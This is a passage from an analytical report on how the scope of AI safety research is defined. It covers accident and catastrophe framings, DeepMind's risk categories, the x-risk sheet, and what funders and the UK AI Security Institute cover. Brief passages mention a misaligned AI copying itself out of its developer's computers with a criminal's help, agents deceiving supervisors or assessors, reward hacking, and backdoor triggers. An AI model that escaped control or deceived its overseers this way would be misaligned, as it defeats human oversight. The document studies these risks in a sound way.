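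This is a strong argument for keeping catastrophe research, and for cooperating where the technical problem is the same. It does less to answer the critics' question of who decides. Better control would let a company stop its chatbot from insulting people, but the company would also be able to choose which insults to stop. The gig workers and migrants Gebru and colleagues speak for would have no more say in that choice than before.

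## Accident research and catastrophe research compared

A field can also be defined by how harm happens, whatever its scale. For example, inspecting bridges for cracks is the same profession whether the bridge is a footbridge or a motorway bridge. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), an early and influential research agenda for AI safety, similarly covered only accidents but included accidents of any size.

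### Accidents of any size

Amodei and colleagues define an accident as a case where a designer had a task in mind and the system built for it "produced harmful and unexpected results". This covers both a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because that is quicker than going around it and a superintelligence that does harm because it has the wrong goal. They preferred to study accidents like the robot's because they thought researchers could discuss accidents productively without extreme scenarios, which tend to produce imprecise speculation.

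"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts its five problems by where the design process goes wrong. The designer may write down the wrong objective. A robot rewarded only for moving a box may knock over a vase in its way, and one rewarded for seeing no mess may switch off its own camera. Sometimes the objective is right but impractical to check often, as when a robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep lost phones, and can't ask the owner about every object. In other cases the objective is right but the learning goes wrong. A robot that experiments with mopping may put a wet mop into a socket, and habits it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

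The size of the harm does matter for some proposed solutions. One idea for protecting the vase is to penalise the robot for any change to the room, but then it would also try to stop other people from changing things. Another is to penalise influence, measured by how much information the robot's choice of action carries about the future. By this measure, a robot that can press a button to cut the power to a million homes has very little influence, just one bit, because it can only press the button or not. A designer who wants the robot to be more careful with that button than with a light switch has to add some measure of how bad the result would be.

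Defining a field by cause also leaves some boundaries unclear. The biased hiring tool fits the 2016 definition quite well, since the vendor wanted to find good applicants and got a harmful result that it presumably didn't expect. Yet Amodei and colleagues put fairness, privacy and security in a separate class of problems, and they strongly supported work on these but didn't discuss them. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), Raji and Dobbe matched three of the original problems with real cases and looked for difficulties that the technical descriptions had left out.

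### Recklessness and bad incentives

By 2019, writers on AI risk commonly divided it into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the system or the system that misbehaved. They added a third category, structure, for harm that comes from the situation people are in.

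One of their examples is the self-driving Uber car that killed someone in early 2018. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. Better vision software therefore wouldn't have saved the victim, although commentators had first blamed the vision system. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

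Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish structural risk from accidents and misuse by asking what would have happened if one person had behaved differently. The harm was an accident or misuse if a more careful engineer or a less malicious user would have made it much less likely, and structural if the risk would have stayed about the same. For example, some historians think European railways, though they worked exactly as designed, helped cause the First World War because their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Similarly, if AI made it easier to find and destroy another country's missiles, a frightened government might strike first in a crisis, even if neither side used AI in the fighting.

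*Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (Krueger, 2023) argues against classifying existential risks ("x-risks") from AI as either accidents or misuse. Krueger expects companies to deploy AI recklessly unless regulation stops them, as companies tend to do when the harm falls on other people. In Krueger's view, calling the resulting disaster an accident makes it sound unpredictable and excuses developers who should have known better. Krueger also rejects "misuse", because almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but people are selfish enough to accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves.

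Several readers didn't hear the word that way. Rohin Shah, later the first-listed author of Google DeepMind's safety plan, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" was the word that suggested nobody in particular had done wrong. Krueger thought this was a good point, but worried that people would then expect developers simply to be more careful, even though their incentives would keep pushing them to be less careful. Steven Byrnes wanted a term for an AI system that kills everyone against its makers' wishes, because newcomers tend to assume the danger is that somebody will do it on purpose. Rob Bensinger thought the main trouble with "accident" was that it sounds minor, like breaking a plate.

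Much of this disagreement is about connotations. The choice of remedy matters more, and there the Uber crash supports Krueger. An investigator who thinks of it as a technical accident will recommend better sensors, while one who asks why the brake was off will recommend changes to deadlines, liability or regulation. Most structural harms also involve somebody's careless decision, so the categories are more useful as questions to ask about a single event than as a way to classify events.

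### Google DeepMind's four areas

Shah and colleagues use four categories, partly because they split what used to be called accidents into misalignment and mistakes. In 2016, reward hacking counted as an accident because the designer didn't want it. In DeepMind's scheme, it is misalignment if the system knows that its developer wouldn't want it, and a mistake if it doesn't.

Imagine a blackout in a city whose electricity grid is under the control of an AI system:

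- If a hacker told an AI system to attack the grid, the blackout is misuse.
- If the controller knew that a transmission line would burn out and overloaded it anyway, against its developer's intentions, this is misalignment.
- In Shah and colleagues' own example, the controller isn't aware that the line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line and burns it out by mistake.
- If competition had led every power company to cut its spare capacity, and no single company could have prevented the blackout by being more careful, the cause is structural.

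The city is equally dark in all four cases, but Shah and colleagues separate them because they call for different precautions. Restricting who can use a model may stop the hacker, but it does nothing about an out-of-date maintenance record. They don't claim that the areas are exhaustive or never overlap. A misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy itself out of the company's computers, which would be both misalignment and misuse.

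The line between misalignment and mistakes depends on what it means for an AI system to know something, and Shah and colleagues define knowledge very broadly. It covers anything in the system that influenced its output, even an "instinctive" bias from training that the system couldn't describe. By that standard, a hiring tool that had learned to mark down foreign names could count as misaligned. DeepMind's plan would still exclude it because the harm isn't severe enough.

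### Why the plan leaves out mistakes

The plan covers misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues leave out structural risks because each tends to need its own solution, often a new norm or institution that an AI developer can't provide. Their reasons for leaving out mistakes are different and more open to question.

Shah and colleagues' main reason for not focusing on mistakes is that no adversary is searching for the weak point, so testing and other standard safety engineering should work about as well for AI mistakes as for human ones. Those practices have already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, although Shah and colleagues admit that this is partly because severe harm is "a very high bar". Where people must defend against an adversary, they expect the same defences to stop mistakes too. They also note that many people are already working to make AI systems more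 capable, which reduces mistakes because mistakes come from a lack of ability or information.

Shah and colleagues make two exceptions. The first is scientific research, where an AI system could invent something terrible without realising it. Their example is "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of life's usual molecules. Scientists happen to have noticed its dangers in advance. The second is military use, where the stakes are extreme and the fear of falling behind may lead a government to deploy a system it doesn't trust.

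They suggest three precautions for cases where developers need more assurance. Governments can keep AI out of some decisions, as the leaders of the United States and China have said they will do with the use of nuclear weapons. Engineers can add a shield, which checks each action before the system carries it out. An AI system that cooled data centres had one to keep it within safe operating limits. Companies can also start in low-stakes settings and move to riskier ones as they fix problems, which is what developers of self-driving cars have done.

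This argument is reasonable if severe harm means something close to extinction. It is hard to think of an innocent mistake in running a power grid that would kill everyone. But it also assumes that people will keep applying safety engineering to AI systems. Uber had a working precaution, and its engineers turned it off. So military rivalry is probably not the only kind of competition that deserves an exception.

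### Speed and tight coupling

The comparison with human mistakes is weakest when an AI system acts much faster than a person. Suppose a human grid controller makes 200 decisions a day and gets 1 in 10,000 dangerously wrong, or one every 50 days. An AI controller that is a hundred times as reliable but makes a million decisions a day will get one dangerously wrong every day. Many of these mistakes will do no damage, and a second system may catch others, but a person often couldn't catch them because the effects would arrive before anyone looked at the screen. Amodei and colleagues gave a similar warning about machines that run industrial processes, and Shah and colleagues themselves say that human supervision gets harder at "machine scale and speed".

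Zwetsloot and Dafoe show how competition can make this worse. They quote Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who expected the United States to build autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed". A commander who kept a person in the loop might then lose to one who didn't.

Copies of one model can also make the same mistake at the same time. Suppose the controllers of ten regional grids each have a 1 in 100 chance of mishandling a rare kind of heatwave. If ten separate teams run the grids and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is 1 in 10²⁰, but it could be 1 in 100 if one AI model runs them all. Real teams share training and textbooks, so their errors are never fully independent, but the difference would still be large. Testing the grids one at a time wouldn't reveal it, because the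 failure rate would be 1% either way.

Shah and colleagues' precautions help with some of this. A staged release would reveal common faults, but not what would happen in a heatwave that hasn't happened yet. A shield could refuse any action that overloads a line if it had accurate information about how much the line could carry. In their example, the controller lacked that information, and a shield that relied on the same maintenance records would allow the action.

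Ordinary safety engineering also relies on knowing what a system is for and how it works. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) observes that programmers explicitly write the control structure of conventional software, while an AI system learns its own and stores it in numbers that people can't read. It concludes that software safety methods alone are not enough. Habli adds that engineers normally start with a specific hazard, such as a car misreading a "slow down" sign in fog, and work out how it might lead to harm. They can do this for a system with one purpose, but the developer of a general-purpose model often avoids naming one, and the company that deploys the model can't see enough of it or its training data to estimate how likely a failure is.

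The sociologist Charles Perrow raises a more basic doubt in *Normal Accidents* (1984), arguing that some systems will have serious accidents however careful their operators are. These systems are complex, so their parts interact in ways nobody planned. They are also tightly coupled, so a fault in one part quickly affects the next and leaves little time to step in. Sooner or later, several failures that might be harmless alone combine to cause an accident, and testing each part separately won't reveal the combination. Safety devices, including shields, can contribute to these accidents because they add more parts.

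Critics of Perrow's theory who study what they call high-reliability organisations point to air traffic control and naval aircraft carriers, which have avoided catastrophes in conditions where Perrow would expect accidents. But these organisations depend heavily on experienced people who notice that something is odd and have time to stop it. An article in HSToday describes AI as increasingly entwined in tightly coupled critical systems. AI could give such people earlier warnings, or it could make decisions too quickly for them to intervene.

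A fast cascade through several AI systems is also hard to place in DeepMind's scheme. It isn't clearly a mistake, because no short series of outputs from one system directly causes the harm. It looks structural, because changing any one system might not prevent it. But in their longer discussion, Shah and colleagues reserve that category for causes that develop slowly enough to leave plenty of time to respond. Their plan doesn't address such a cascade, whichever category it falls into.

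DeepMind's exclusion of mistakes is therefore easier to defend as a way of dividing up work than as a definition of AI safety. A company can sensibly leave power-grid failures to grid engineers. But if everyone in AI safety did the same, the grid engineers would have to work out by themselves how a learned controller might fail. The exclusion is also less convincing under a severity threshold of thousands of deaths, because a long winter blackout could cause that many.

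### Where the two kinds of work overlap

The table below uses "accident" in the narrower sense of a mistake, meaning harm that neither the user nor the AI system intended or foresaw. It sets the threshold for mass casualties at 1,000 deaths. The two examples on the left have happened, while those on the right are hypothetical.

| | Fewer than 1,000 deaths | 1,000 deaths or more |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | Uber's self-driving car kills one person | An AI controller overloads a transmission line, and the long blackout kills thousands |
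| Not an accident | A fraudster uses AI to impersonate somebody in a scam call | An amateur makes and releases a pathogen with a model's help |

Accident researchers work on the cases in the top row, and researchers who apply a threshold of 1,000 deaths work on those in the right-hand column. Only the blackout is in both. DeepMind's plan is narrower than either approach because it sets a higher threshold and leaves out mistakes and structural risks. Neither group of researchers covers the scam call, which police, banks and security researchers handle.

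Accident research and catastrophe research share more methods than subjects. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say accident researchers are especially interested in robustness and interpretability. Shah and colleagues want to use both to address misalignment. They also rely on monitoring, which accident researchers need to catch faults early, and they recommend staged release to guard against mistakes. A company can also use staged release to watch for criminals before it gives everyone access. An interpretability tool that shows why a car ignored a stop sign might also help show whether a model is hiding its aims, although Shah and colleagues say the research isn't advanced enough for that yet.

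Even when two groups share a method, one group's work may not meet the other's needs. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, give the example of sending a message. To detect random errors, the sender can attach a checksum, a short number calculated from the message, and the recipient repeats the calculation to see whether it matches. An attacker can change the message and calculate a new checksum, so to detect tampering the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key.

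The secret-key code also detects random errors, which supports Shah and colleagues' claim that defences against an adversary will often stop mistakes too. But a defence stops only the failures it checks for. A monitor that flags requests for help with bioweapons won't detect that a grid controller has an old maintenance record. Lin and colleagues also warn that training a model hard against attacks may make it less accurate or less fair on ordinary inputs.

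Research that succeeds in preventing accidents can make misuse worse. Shah and colleagues say that making AI systems more capable is a major part of reducing their mistakes. A model that makes fewer errors in biology is safer in a hospital, but it is also more useful to somebody who wants to make a pathogen. This is a good reason to study misuse separately, and it applies regardless of how many people the misuse could kill.

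Misuse and structural risk are the main gaps in accident research. The system that helps a fraudster imitate a voice may be working perfectly, as the railways were in 1914. Catastrophe research has a different gap, the small accidents that happen often, like those of the health-advice chatbot that contributes to one death a week. (Whether small accidents also give warning of large ones is a separate question.)

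Lin and colleagues would use the difference in methods to define the fields. They take AI safety to cover unintended harm of any size, from a wrong diagnosis to extinction by a misaligned system, and AI security to cover deliberate attacks. Of the two projects competing for a grant at the beginning of this report, the hiring audit would then be AI safety, because the bias is unintended, and the pathogen test would mostly be AI security. A severity threshold would count the pathogen test as AI safety and exclude the hiring audit, which is almost the reverse. Lin and colleagues accept that the two fields would still have to work together, since a hacker who takes over a self-driving car can cause the same crash as a faulty sensor.

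### What safety engineers count as harm

Safety engineers defined safety by cause and likelihood long before anyone applied the word to AI. Habli, who works in that tradition, treats unintended harm as an accident and malicious harm as a security event. Harm can be deliberate without being a security problem, as when a surgeon cuts a patient for a good reason. Habli and the international standards for electronic systems and cars define safety by acceptable risk, so even a large harm may be acceptable if it is unlikely enough.

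This tradition does limit the kinds of harm it counts, mainly to damage to health, property and the environment. Fearnley and Habli describe the later expansion as "concept creep", a term from the psychologist Nick Haslam. Concepts can creep vertically, to include milder cases, or horizontally, to include new kinds of thing. "Bullying", for example, once meant repeated, intentional aggression by a stronger child. It now also covers single or unintended acts (vertical creep) and the behaviour of adults at work (horizontal creep).

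In AI, Fearnley and Habli count lower emotional wellbeing as vertical creep, because the older definition included trauma and other severe psychological injuries but not a bad mood. They count systemic injustice and existential risk as horizontal creep, the latter partly because it includes humanity losing control over its future as well as physical harm.

Fearnley and Habli decline to say whether the expansion is good overall. They think it may help engineers notice how different harms interact, and that it requires developers who claim a system is safe to say which harms the claim covers and who would suffer them. They also see drawbacks, including factional disputes and a heavier workload. They quote the philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained that the declaration from the UK's 2023 summit stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". They warn that if everything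 is a safety issue, the word "safety" may become useless in practice.

The argument for widening the definition is that its old limits reflected what older machines could do. A badly designed cockpit could tire a pilot, but an AI system can hold long conversations with a lonely teenager. Habli and McDermid (2024), in *AI Safety*, told fellow safety engineers that AI was putting pressure on them to rethink the boundaries of their field. Safety engineers have moved those boundaries before, adding environmental damage fairly recently.

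*Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025) proposes a limited extension, to psychological harm. One of its cases is Dora, an automated assistant that telephones patients of Britain's National Health Service. If Dora handles all the easy consultations, doctors see only the difficult ones and may burn out faster, and tired doctors make more errors. To assess risks like this, the paper proposes adapting existing tools such as the bow-tie diagram. Engineers put an unwanted event, such as a chatbot producing abusive text, in the middle of the diagram, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Then they add controls that could interrupt each path, such as testing the chatbot with hostile questions before release.

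The bar for psychological harm is low, since it includes frustration and sadness, but this doesn't make every annoying chatbot unsafe. Engineers would record the harm and then judge whether its risk was acceptable, based on its severity and likelihood. This is a practical alternative to a severity threshold because engineers can dismiss a trivial harm after looking at it, but still have it on record if it turns out to affect millions of people.

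Fearnley and colleagues would leave systemic harms such as discrimination to AI ethics, because these harms develop slowly and depend on politics, culture and the economy, so engineers have no good way to estimate their likelihood. This describes the erosion of democracy fairly, but it is a weaker reason to exclude the hiring tool, whose bias an auditor can measure in an afternoon. The objection also applies at least as well to extinction, since nobody can estimate its likelihood with any confidence.

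## How a threshold decides which research projects count

A severity threshold is easier to apply to an accident than to a research project. Investigators can count the people an accident killed, but a proposed project hasn't prevented any harm yet, and it may involve a small model that could hardly hurt anybody. To decide whether the project counts, a reviewer has to imagine a future disaster and judge whether the research would help prevent it.

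### The x-risk sheet

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) includes a questionnaire, the x-risk sheet, to help researchers make this judgement about their own papers. Seven of its fifteen questions need a written answer, and the other eight are boxes to tick if a possible weakness applies.

| Questions | What researchers write or tick |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | How the work reduces existential risk, which dangers it reduces directly, and which it reduces indirectly |
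| 4 | A future scenario in which it could prevent sudden, large-scale loss of life |
| 5–8 (boxes) | The results are fragile; no practical system is likely to do the task much better than people; the method depends on human reliability; using it would cost ability or profit |
| 9–10 | How the work improves safety more than general ability, and how it might still speed up dangerous AI |
| 11–14 (boxes) | The work advances ordinary AI tasks; it helps with general goals such as planning; the skill goes with general intelligence; the safety gain comes from making AI more capable |
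| 15 | Any other doubts or clarifications |

No single answer disqualifies a paper, and there is no total score. Question 4 comes closest to a severity threshold. Hendrycks and Mazeika included it to identify research that might be useful but couldn't prevent a catastrophe that kills many people. Researchers doing such work can instead describe a scenario in which it would be "highly beneficial".

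Question 4 sets no minimum number of deaths, and it doesn't quite match the sheet's subject, existential risk. One of the eight hazards Hendrycks and Mazeika list is enfeeblement, in which people hand over so many tasks to machines that they can no longer govern themselves. That could happen without sudden deaths, so a researcher working on it might have to answer the alternative question. Someone working on explosions in chemical plants could easily answer the main question, although no such explosion would threaten humanity's future.

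Question 3, on indirect effects, makes the test much wider. Hendrycks and Mazeika think requiring every project to reduce a risk directly is simplistic, because accidents in complex systems usually have many contributing causes. For example, a researcher who makes a safety feature cheaper might prevent a disaster years later because a company in a hurry includes it after all. Their list of contributing factors also includes audits, incident reports, documentation, standards and safety culture. This account of accidents is sensible, but almost any careful piece of research improves something on the list.

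The questions about general ability are included because research meant to make AI safer can also make it more powerful. For instance, training a model on its users' preferences also makes it more capable, since users prefer smarter models. Hendrycks and Mazeika advise researchers to measure both effects. One of their examples is anomaly detection, in which a model flags inputs unlike anything it has seen before. More accurate image classifiers tend to be better at this, so a new method should improve detection by more than its gain in accuracy would predict, as they show some methods do.

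This is the most testable part of the sheet because it relies on measurements of current models. It also excludes some work that saves lives. A diagnostic model that makes fewer mistakes because it has more medical knowledge might prevent thousands of deaths, but its developers would have to tick the box for safety gained through capability. The assumption, as in Google DeepMind's plan, is that plenty of other people are already working on such improvements.

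### A worked example: adversarial training

Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in five sheets as examples, including one for a 2018 paper by Aleksander Madry and colleagues on adversarial training, which makes image classifiers harder to fool. An attacker can alter a photograph's pixels so slightly that a person sees no difference but the classifier gives the wrong answer. Madry and colleagues used an algorithm to search for the worst alterations during training, so that the classifier learned to resist them.

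Hendrycks and Mazeika connect this to existential risk by imagining a future AI system whose goal is to get a high score from a second neural network, which has learned to recognise what people value. The score is a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for what people want. The system might find actions that score well but that people would hate, much as an attacker changes pixels to fool a classifier. Adversarial training could make the scoring network harder to fool. In answer to question 4, they add that the consequences could be catastrophic if the system had "significant power over human lives".

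At least five things would have to be true for the 2018 paper to prevent mass death in this way:

- Developers use a learned score as the goal of a powerful AI system.
- They give that system control over many lives.
- The system is capable enough to find flaws in the score.
- A method for resisting small changes to pixels also works on the plans of an AI agent.
- Developers are willing to pay for it.

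If each condition had a 50% chance of holding once the ones before it held, the whole story would have about a 3% chance of coming true. At 80% each, the chance would be 33%. Researchers filling in the sheet don't have to estimate these probabilities, so a far-fetched story and a fairly likely one can look equally good.

Hendrycks and Mazeika concede some of the weak points, including that the way Madry and colleagues measured small changes to an image may be irrelevant to a proxy for human values. They also tick the box for competitive pressure, because adversarial training makes a classifier less accurate on ordinary images and much more expensive to train. Most companies that use image classifiers do without it. But on the other half of the sheet, the same drawbacks count in the paper's favour, since a method that makes models worse at ordinary tasks is unlikely to speed up AI progress.

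Later experience has weakened the fourth condition. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP*, a 2025 guide for people applying for grants in technical AI safety, describes adversarial training as generalising poorly when applied to language models. The funder wanted alternatives such as latent adversarial training, in which researchers look for harmful patterns in a model's internal activity instead of harmful inputs. If that method helps to control a dangerous system, the 2018 paper may have contributed, though in a way not predicted in its x-risk sheet.

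The other four sheets have similar stories. One covers 25 text-based adventure games for testing whether AI agents behave morally. Hendrycks and Mazeika admit that the games offer few opportunities to seek power, but argue that an AI system in charge of safety-critical equipment could do massive harm if it didn't understand basic human values. Another sheet covers a method of finding "trojans", hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. It starts with trojans in self-driving cars, which could kill a few people, and moves on to one that unlocks a drug-design service and lets somebody make a biological weapon.

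In all five cases, the answer to question 4 is a story about danger. This doesn't prove that every paper would pass, because the five were chosen as examples of work that reduces existential risk. But without an example of a paper that fails, it is hard to know what would count as too weak a link.

### Twenty-nine research directions

Critch and Krueger (2020) had earlier assessed whole areas of research instead of single papers. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, they chose 29 directions that researchers could pursue in a way that makes human extinction less likely. They focused on extinction because it is concrete and nearly everyone agrees that it would be bad, while covering other global catastrophes from AI would have required more speculation.

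Each direction comes with a scenario in which it might help, existing research to build on, possible side effects, and a comparison with something familiar from human society. One direction is to make AI systems report their confidence accurately, so that answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. The comparison is with a salesman who says that his investments have more than a 95% chance of doubling, when only 65% of them have done so. In the scenario, before developers release a powerful system, they ask for a reliable estimate of the chance that it is safe.

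A possible side effect of confidence reports is that they help companies develop AI faster but fail on the most dangerous systems, perhaps because such a system could plan to deceive the people assessing it. Critch and Krueger found potential side effects in every research direction, and wrote that excluding directions with any would have left "a very empty document". Discussing these side effects makes their assessment more balanced than a list of benefits. They also say that their scenarios are not forecasts, and they don't rank the directions.

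Critch and Krueger's approach can bring in a lot of AI ethics. They accept that unfairness in today's AI systems doesn't threaten human survival, and that people often don't regard it as a safety problem. But they argue that if AI became powerful enough to affect the whole world, ethical failures in how people govern it could threaten human survival, just as badly governed institutions can endanger the public now. That is a good reason for safety and ethics researchers to work together, but it is less useful for deciding what to exclude, since a hiring audit could count as early practice in governing AI fairly.

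Critch and Krueger called their method "highly rudimentary" and hoped others would improve it. The two recent calls for proposals described next use neither their method nor the x-risk sheet in the application process. But both calls share the two methods' central step, in which somebody explains how the research could help prevent a catastrophe.

### What funders ask for

Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, offered about $40 million in 2025 through its *Request for Proposals* for technical AI safety research. The call lists 21 research areas and describes two situations that worry the funder, but it sets no minimum number of deaths. In the first situation, AI agents about as capable as people develop goals that conflict with those of their developers and users. In the second, AI systems become far more capable than people and today's safety methods stop working.

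The funder warned that it might ask applicants to connect their proposals to these situations. Most could have done so easily, because the funder had already explained why it cared about each area. A researcher could propose a better way to detect hidden triggers in language models without writing about extinction. The call also invited people who had "barely thought about" the topics.

The guide to the 21 areas also filters projects by how a model fails. In its first area, on inputs that make models misbehave, a project must study cases where a model competently pursues a goal it shouldn't have. Cases where the model merely hallucinates, misunderstands or makes a mistake don't qualify, because the funder expects those failures to disappear as models improve. So a project on an agent that deliberately deceives its supervisor about a trivial office task would be eligible, while one on a medical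 chatbot that gives fatal advice out of ignorance would not. The funder admits that the line between the two kinds of failure is unclear.

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, explicitly ruled out work without "likely major relevance to global catastrophic risks from AI". Its first criterion was whether an applicant had a plausible strategy for making such catastrophes less likely or less severe. Yet one example of a fundable project was a database of AI incidents. Most incidents in it would probably be far from catastrophic, so its value for reducing catastrophic risk would be largely indirect.

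Coefficient Giving also funds work on other effects of AI, under a different heading. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) announced a Coefficient Giving programme worth $10–30 million on how AI will affect health and wellbeing, particularly for people in poorer countries. A project that is too small-scale for the governance call might therefore still get money from the same organisation, so it may matter little to the researchers whether their work is called AI safety.

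Other funders set different limits. EA Funds is replacing its Long-Term Future Fund with a Transformative AI Fund, which will consider work unrelated to global catastrophic risk but expects it to be a small minority of grants. Its examples are "flourishing futures" and digital sentience, neither of which is close to a hiring audit. Schmidt Sciences limits its call by type of system. Its *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* offers grants of up to $5 million or more for technical research on risks from frontier AI systems. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 of computing credits for safety research on models that anyone can download, with a deliberately open list of topics.

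Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals*, by contrast, focuses on who leads the work. Ten philanthropies back this $10 million programme for projects on education, jobs and culture in the United States, and they want the people most affected by AI to set the goals. An audit led by job applicants would fit much better here than in a fund limited to catastrophic harms. A test of whether a model can help make a pathogen probably wouldn't fit, even if it could save many lives.

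### What the UK's institute left out

Governments also decide which projects count through the remits they set for their research bodies. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave the new institute the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". In February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. His letter to a parliamentary committee (UK Parliament, *Letter AI Security Institute*, 2025) lists chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples of its work. The institute would not focus on "issues such as bias or freedom of speech".

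The threshold depends on whether a harm has to do with security or crime, not on the number of deaths. The institute therefore covers the kind of scam that costs one pensioner £5,000, but not a biased tool that rejects thousands of qualified applicants. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* also announced a team to study the criminal misuse of AI with the Home Office.

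Kyle insisted that the new name reflected what the institute had always focused on. He told MPs that the department dealt with bias elsewhere, for example through a "fairness innovation challenge" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that the government had promised to tackle these harms through the renamed institute, and that it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for them.

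Both could be right about the past, since the institute could list discrimination among its concerns in 2024 without doing much work on it. Kyle's argument also has some force, because scientists who test models for dangerous knowledge of biology aren't obviously the right people to decide what counts as discrimination. But moving a subject to another team protects people only if that team has the staff and money to deal with it, and a single innovation challenge is weak evidence that it does.

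The stated mission of the AI Security Institute, now part of the Cabinet Office, is to give governments a scientific understanding of "the risks posed by advanced AI". On its own, that wording would cover a hiring tool built on an advanced model. A reader would also need Kyle's statements to know whether the institute would study such a tool.

### Six projects under four scopes

Imagine that six teams apply to the same fund:

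- One team audits a hiring tool for bias.
- Another makes a language model resist jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get around its safeguards.
- A third develops an interpretability tool.
- Another improves how a chatbot responds to users who are thinking about suicide.
- A team of biologists tests whether a model can help an amateur make a pathogen.
- The last team makes an AI agent that controls a power grid more reliable.

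The fund could apply any of four rules to their applications. It might support only work against extinction, or only work against single events that kill at least 1,000 people. It might support work on accidents of any size, with "accidents" used in the narrower sense of mistakes, or it might support work on every harm. In the table, "direct" means that the team works on the failure that would cause the harm. "Indirect" means that the project would help only through other research, systems or institutions.

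| Project | Extinction only | Mass casualties | Accidents of any size | All harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring-bias audit | Indirect | Indirect | Direct | Direct |
| Jailbreak resistance | Indirect | Direct | Indirect | Direct |
| Interpretability | Indirect | Indirect | Indirect | Indirect |
| Responses to suicidal users | Indirect | Indirect | Direct | Direct |
| Pathogen-assistance tests | Direct | Direct | Indirect | Direct |
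| Grid-control reliability | Indirect | Direct | Direct | Direct |

Some of these verdicts are debatable. The pathogen tests have a direct claim under the extinction rule only if a pathogen could kill everyone. Coefficient Giving takes that possibility seriously, warning in its 2026 call for biosecurity proposals that AI may increase existential risk by making new biological weapons easier to develop. Someone who thinks isolated communities would survive any pandemic would say the tests have no direct claim under this rule. Under the accident rule, the hiring audit has a direct claim only if a lost job counts as harm, which it usually wouldn't in traditional safety engineering.

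The suicide project would not directly qualify under the mass-casualty rule, however many lives it saved over the years, because no single event it prevented would have killed 1,000 people. Its team would need an indirect argument, perhaps that learning to stop a chatbot from encouraging self-harm will help developers control how later models influence millions of people.

Jailbreak resistance and the pathogen tests both concern deliberate misuse, so they need an indirect argument to count under the accident rule. The jailbreak team could argue that a model trained to resist hostile inputs will also handle unusual inputs that arise by accident. The biologists could argue that their tests will show when a model might lead a well-meaning scientist into an experiment whose danger neither the scientist nor the model detects.

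The grid project has a strong direct claim under three of the rules, and for extinction its team can adapt a published argument. Hendrycks and Mazeika support research on computer security by suggesting that cyber-attacks on infrastructure such as power grids could cause political turmoil and conflict between great powers, which might then race to build devastating weapons, including AI weapons. A team that prevents accidental blackouts could make much the same argument.

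Half of the 24 verdicts in the table rest on an indirect effect. If the fund's reviewers accept all of these effects, every project qualifies under every rule. If they accept direct effects alone, only the pathogen tests qualify for the extinction fund. Interpretability, the largest group of safety papers in Silva and Oduro's count, would then not qualify even for a fund open to all harms, because understanding a model's internals prevents harm only when somebody uses that understanding.

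Reviewers have to accept some indirect effects and reject others. They could reasonably choose by asking how much of each proposed chain of effects researchers can test now. The interpretability team could train a model with a hidden harmful goal and check whether its tool finds it. Coefficient Giving's 2025 guide recommends this kind of research with deliberately corrupted models and compares it to a "challenge trial". The hiring team can't run a similar test of the claim that unfair hiring weakens a society until it collapses. Interpretability therefore has a better case under the extinction rule, though a successful test on a planted goal doesn't show that the tool would find one that arose by itself in a more capable model.

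Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest another approach, which is to choose research problems by considering importance, neglectedness and tractability together. They warn researchers not to dismiss a problem just because it scores poorly on neglectedness. In their rough ratings, adversarial robustness gets the top mark for importance and the lowest for neglectedness. The same reasoning would count against rejecting a project only because the harm it addresses is less severe, since the suicide project might do more good than an interpretability tool with a tiny chance of preventing an extinction.

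### Anyone can write a catastrophe story

The team auditing the hiring tool could answer question 4 of the x-risk sheet with a scenario in which each step is possible. In a few years, laboratories that store dangerous pathogens use AI systems to choose their staff. One system learns to favour applicants who never complain, so the laboratories gradually lose the people who would have reported a leak. A leak then kills thousands of people, and an audit could have exposed this bias years earlier. For question 3, the team could add that its work improves audits, standards and safety culture, all of which are on Hendrycks and Mazeika's list.

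A second team, planning the same audit, might write that it will help a few thousand job applicants and probably has nothing to do with mass death. That description is more accurate, but under a severity threshold the team would lose its grant for giving it. This is a more basic problem than the gatekeeping that Harding and Kirk-Giannini complain about, because the first team doesn't have to believe its own story.

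Researchers may also fail to mention catastrophe even when their work is relevant to it. In 2020, Critch and Krueger knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI at length. One reason they gave is that most work relevant to existential safety also helps with smaller problems, and researchers prefer to justify the work by those problems because they are more concrete. A reviewer who relied on researchers' stated motives would have missed much of the research that Critch and Krueger considered useful.

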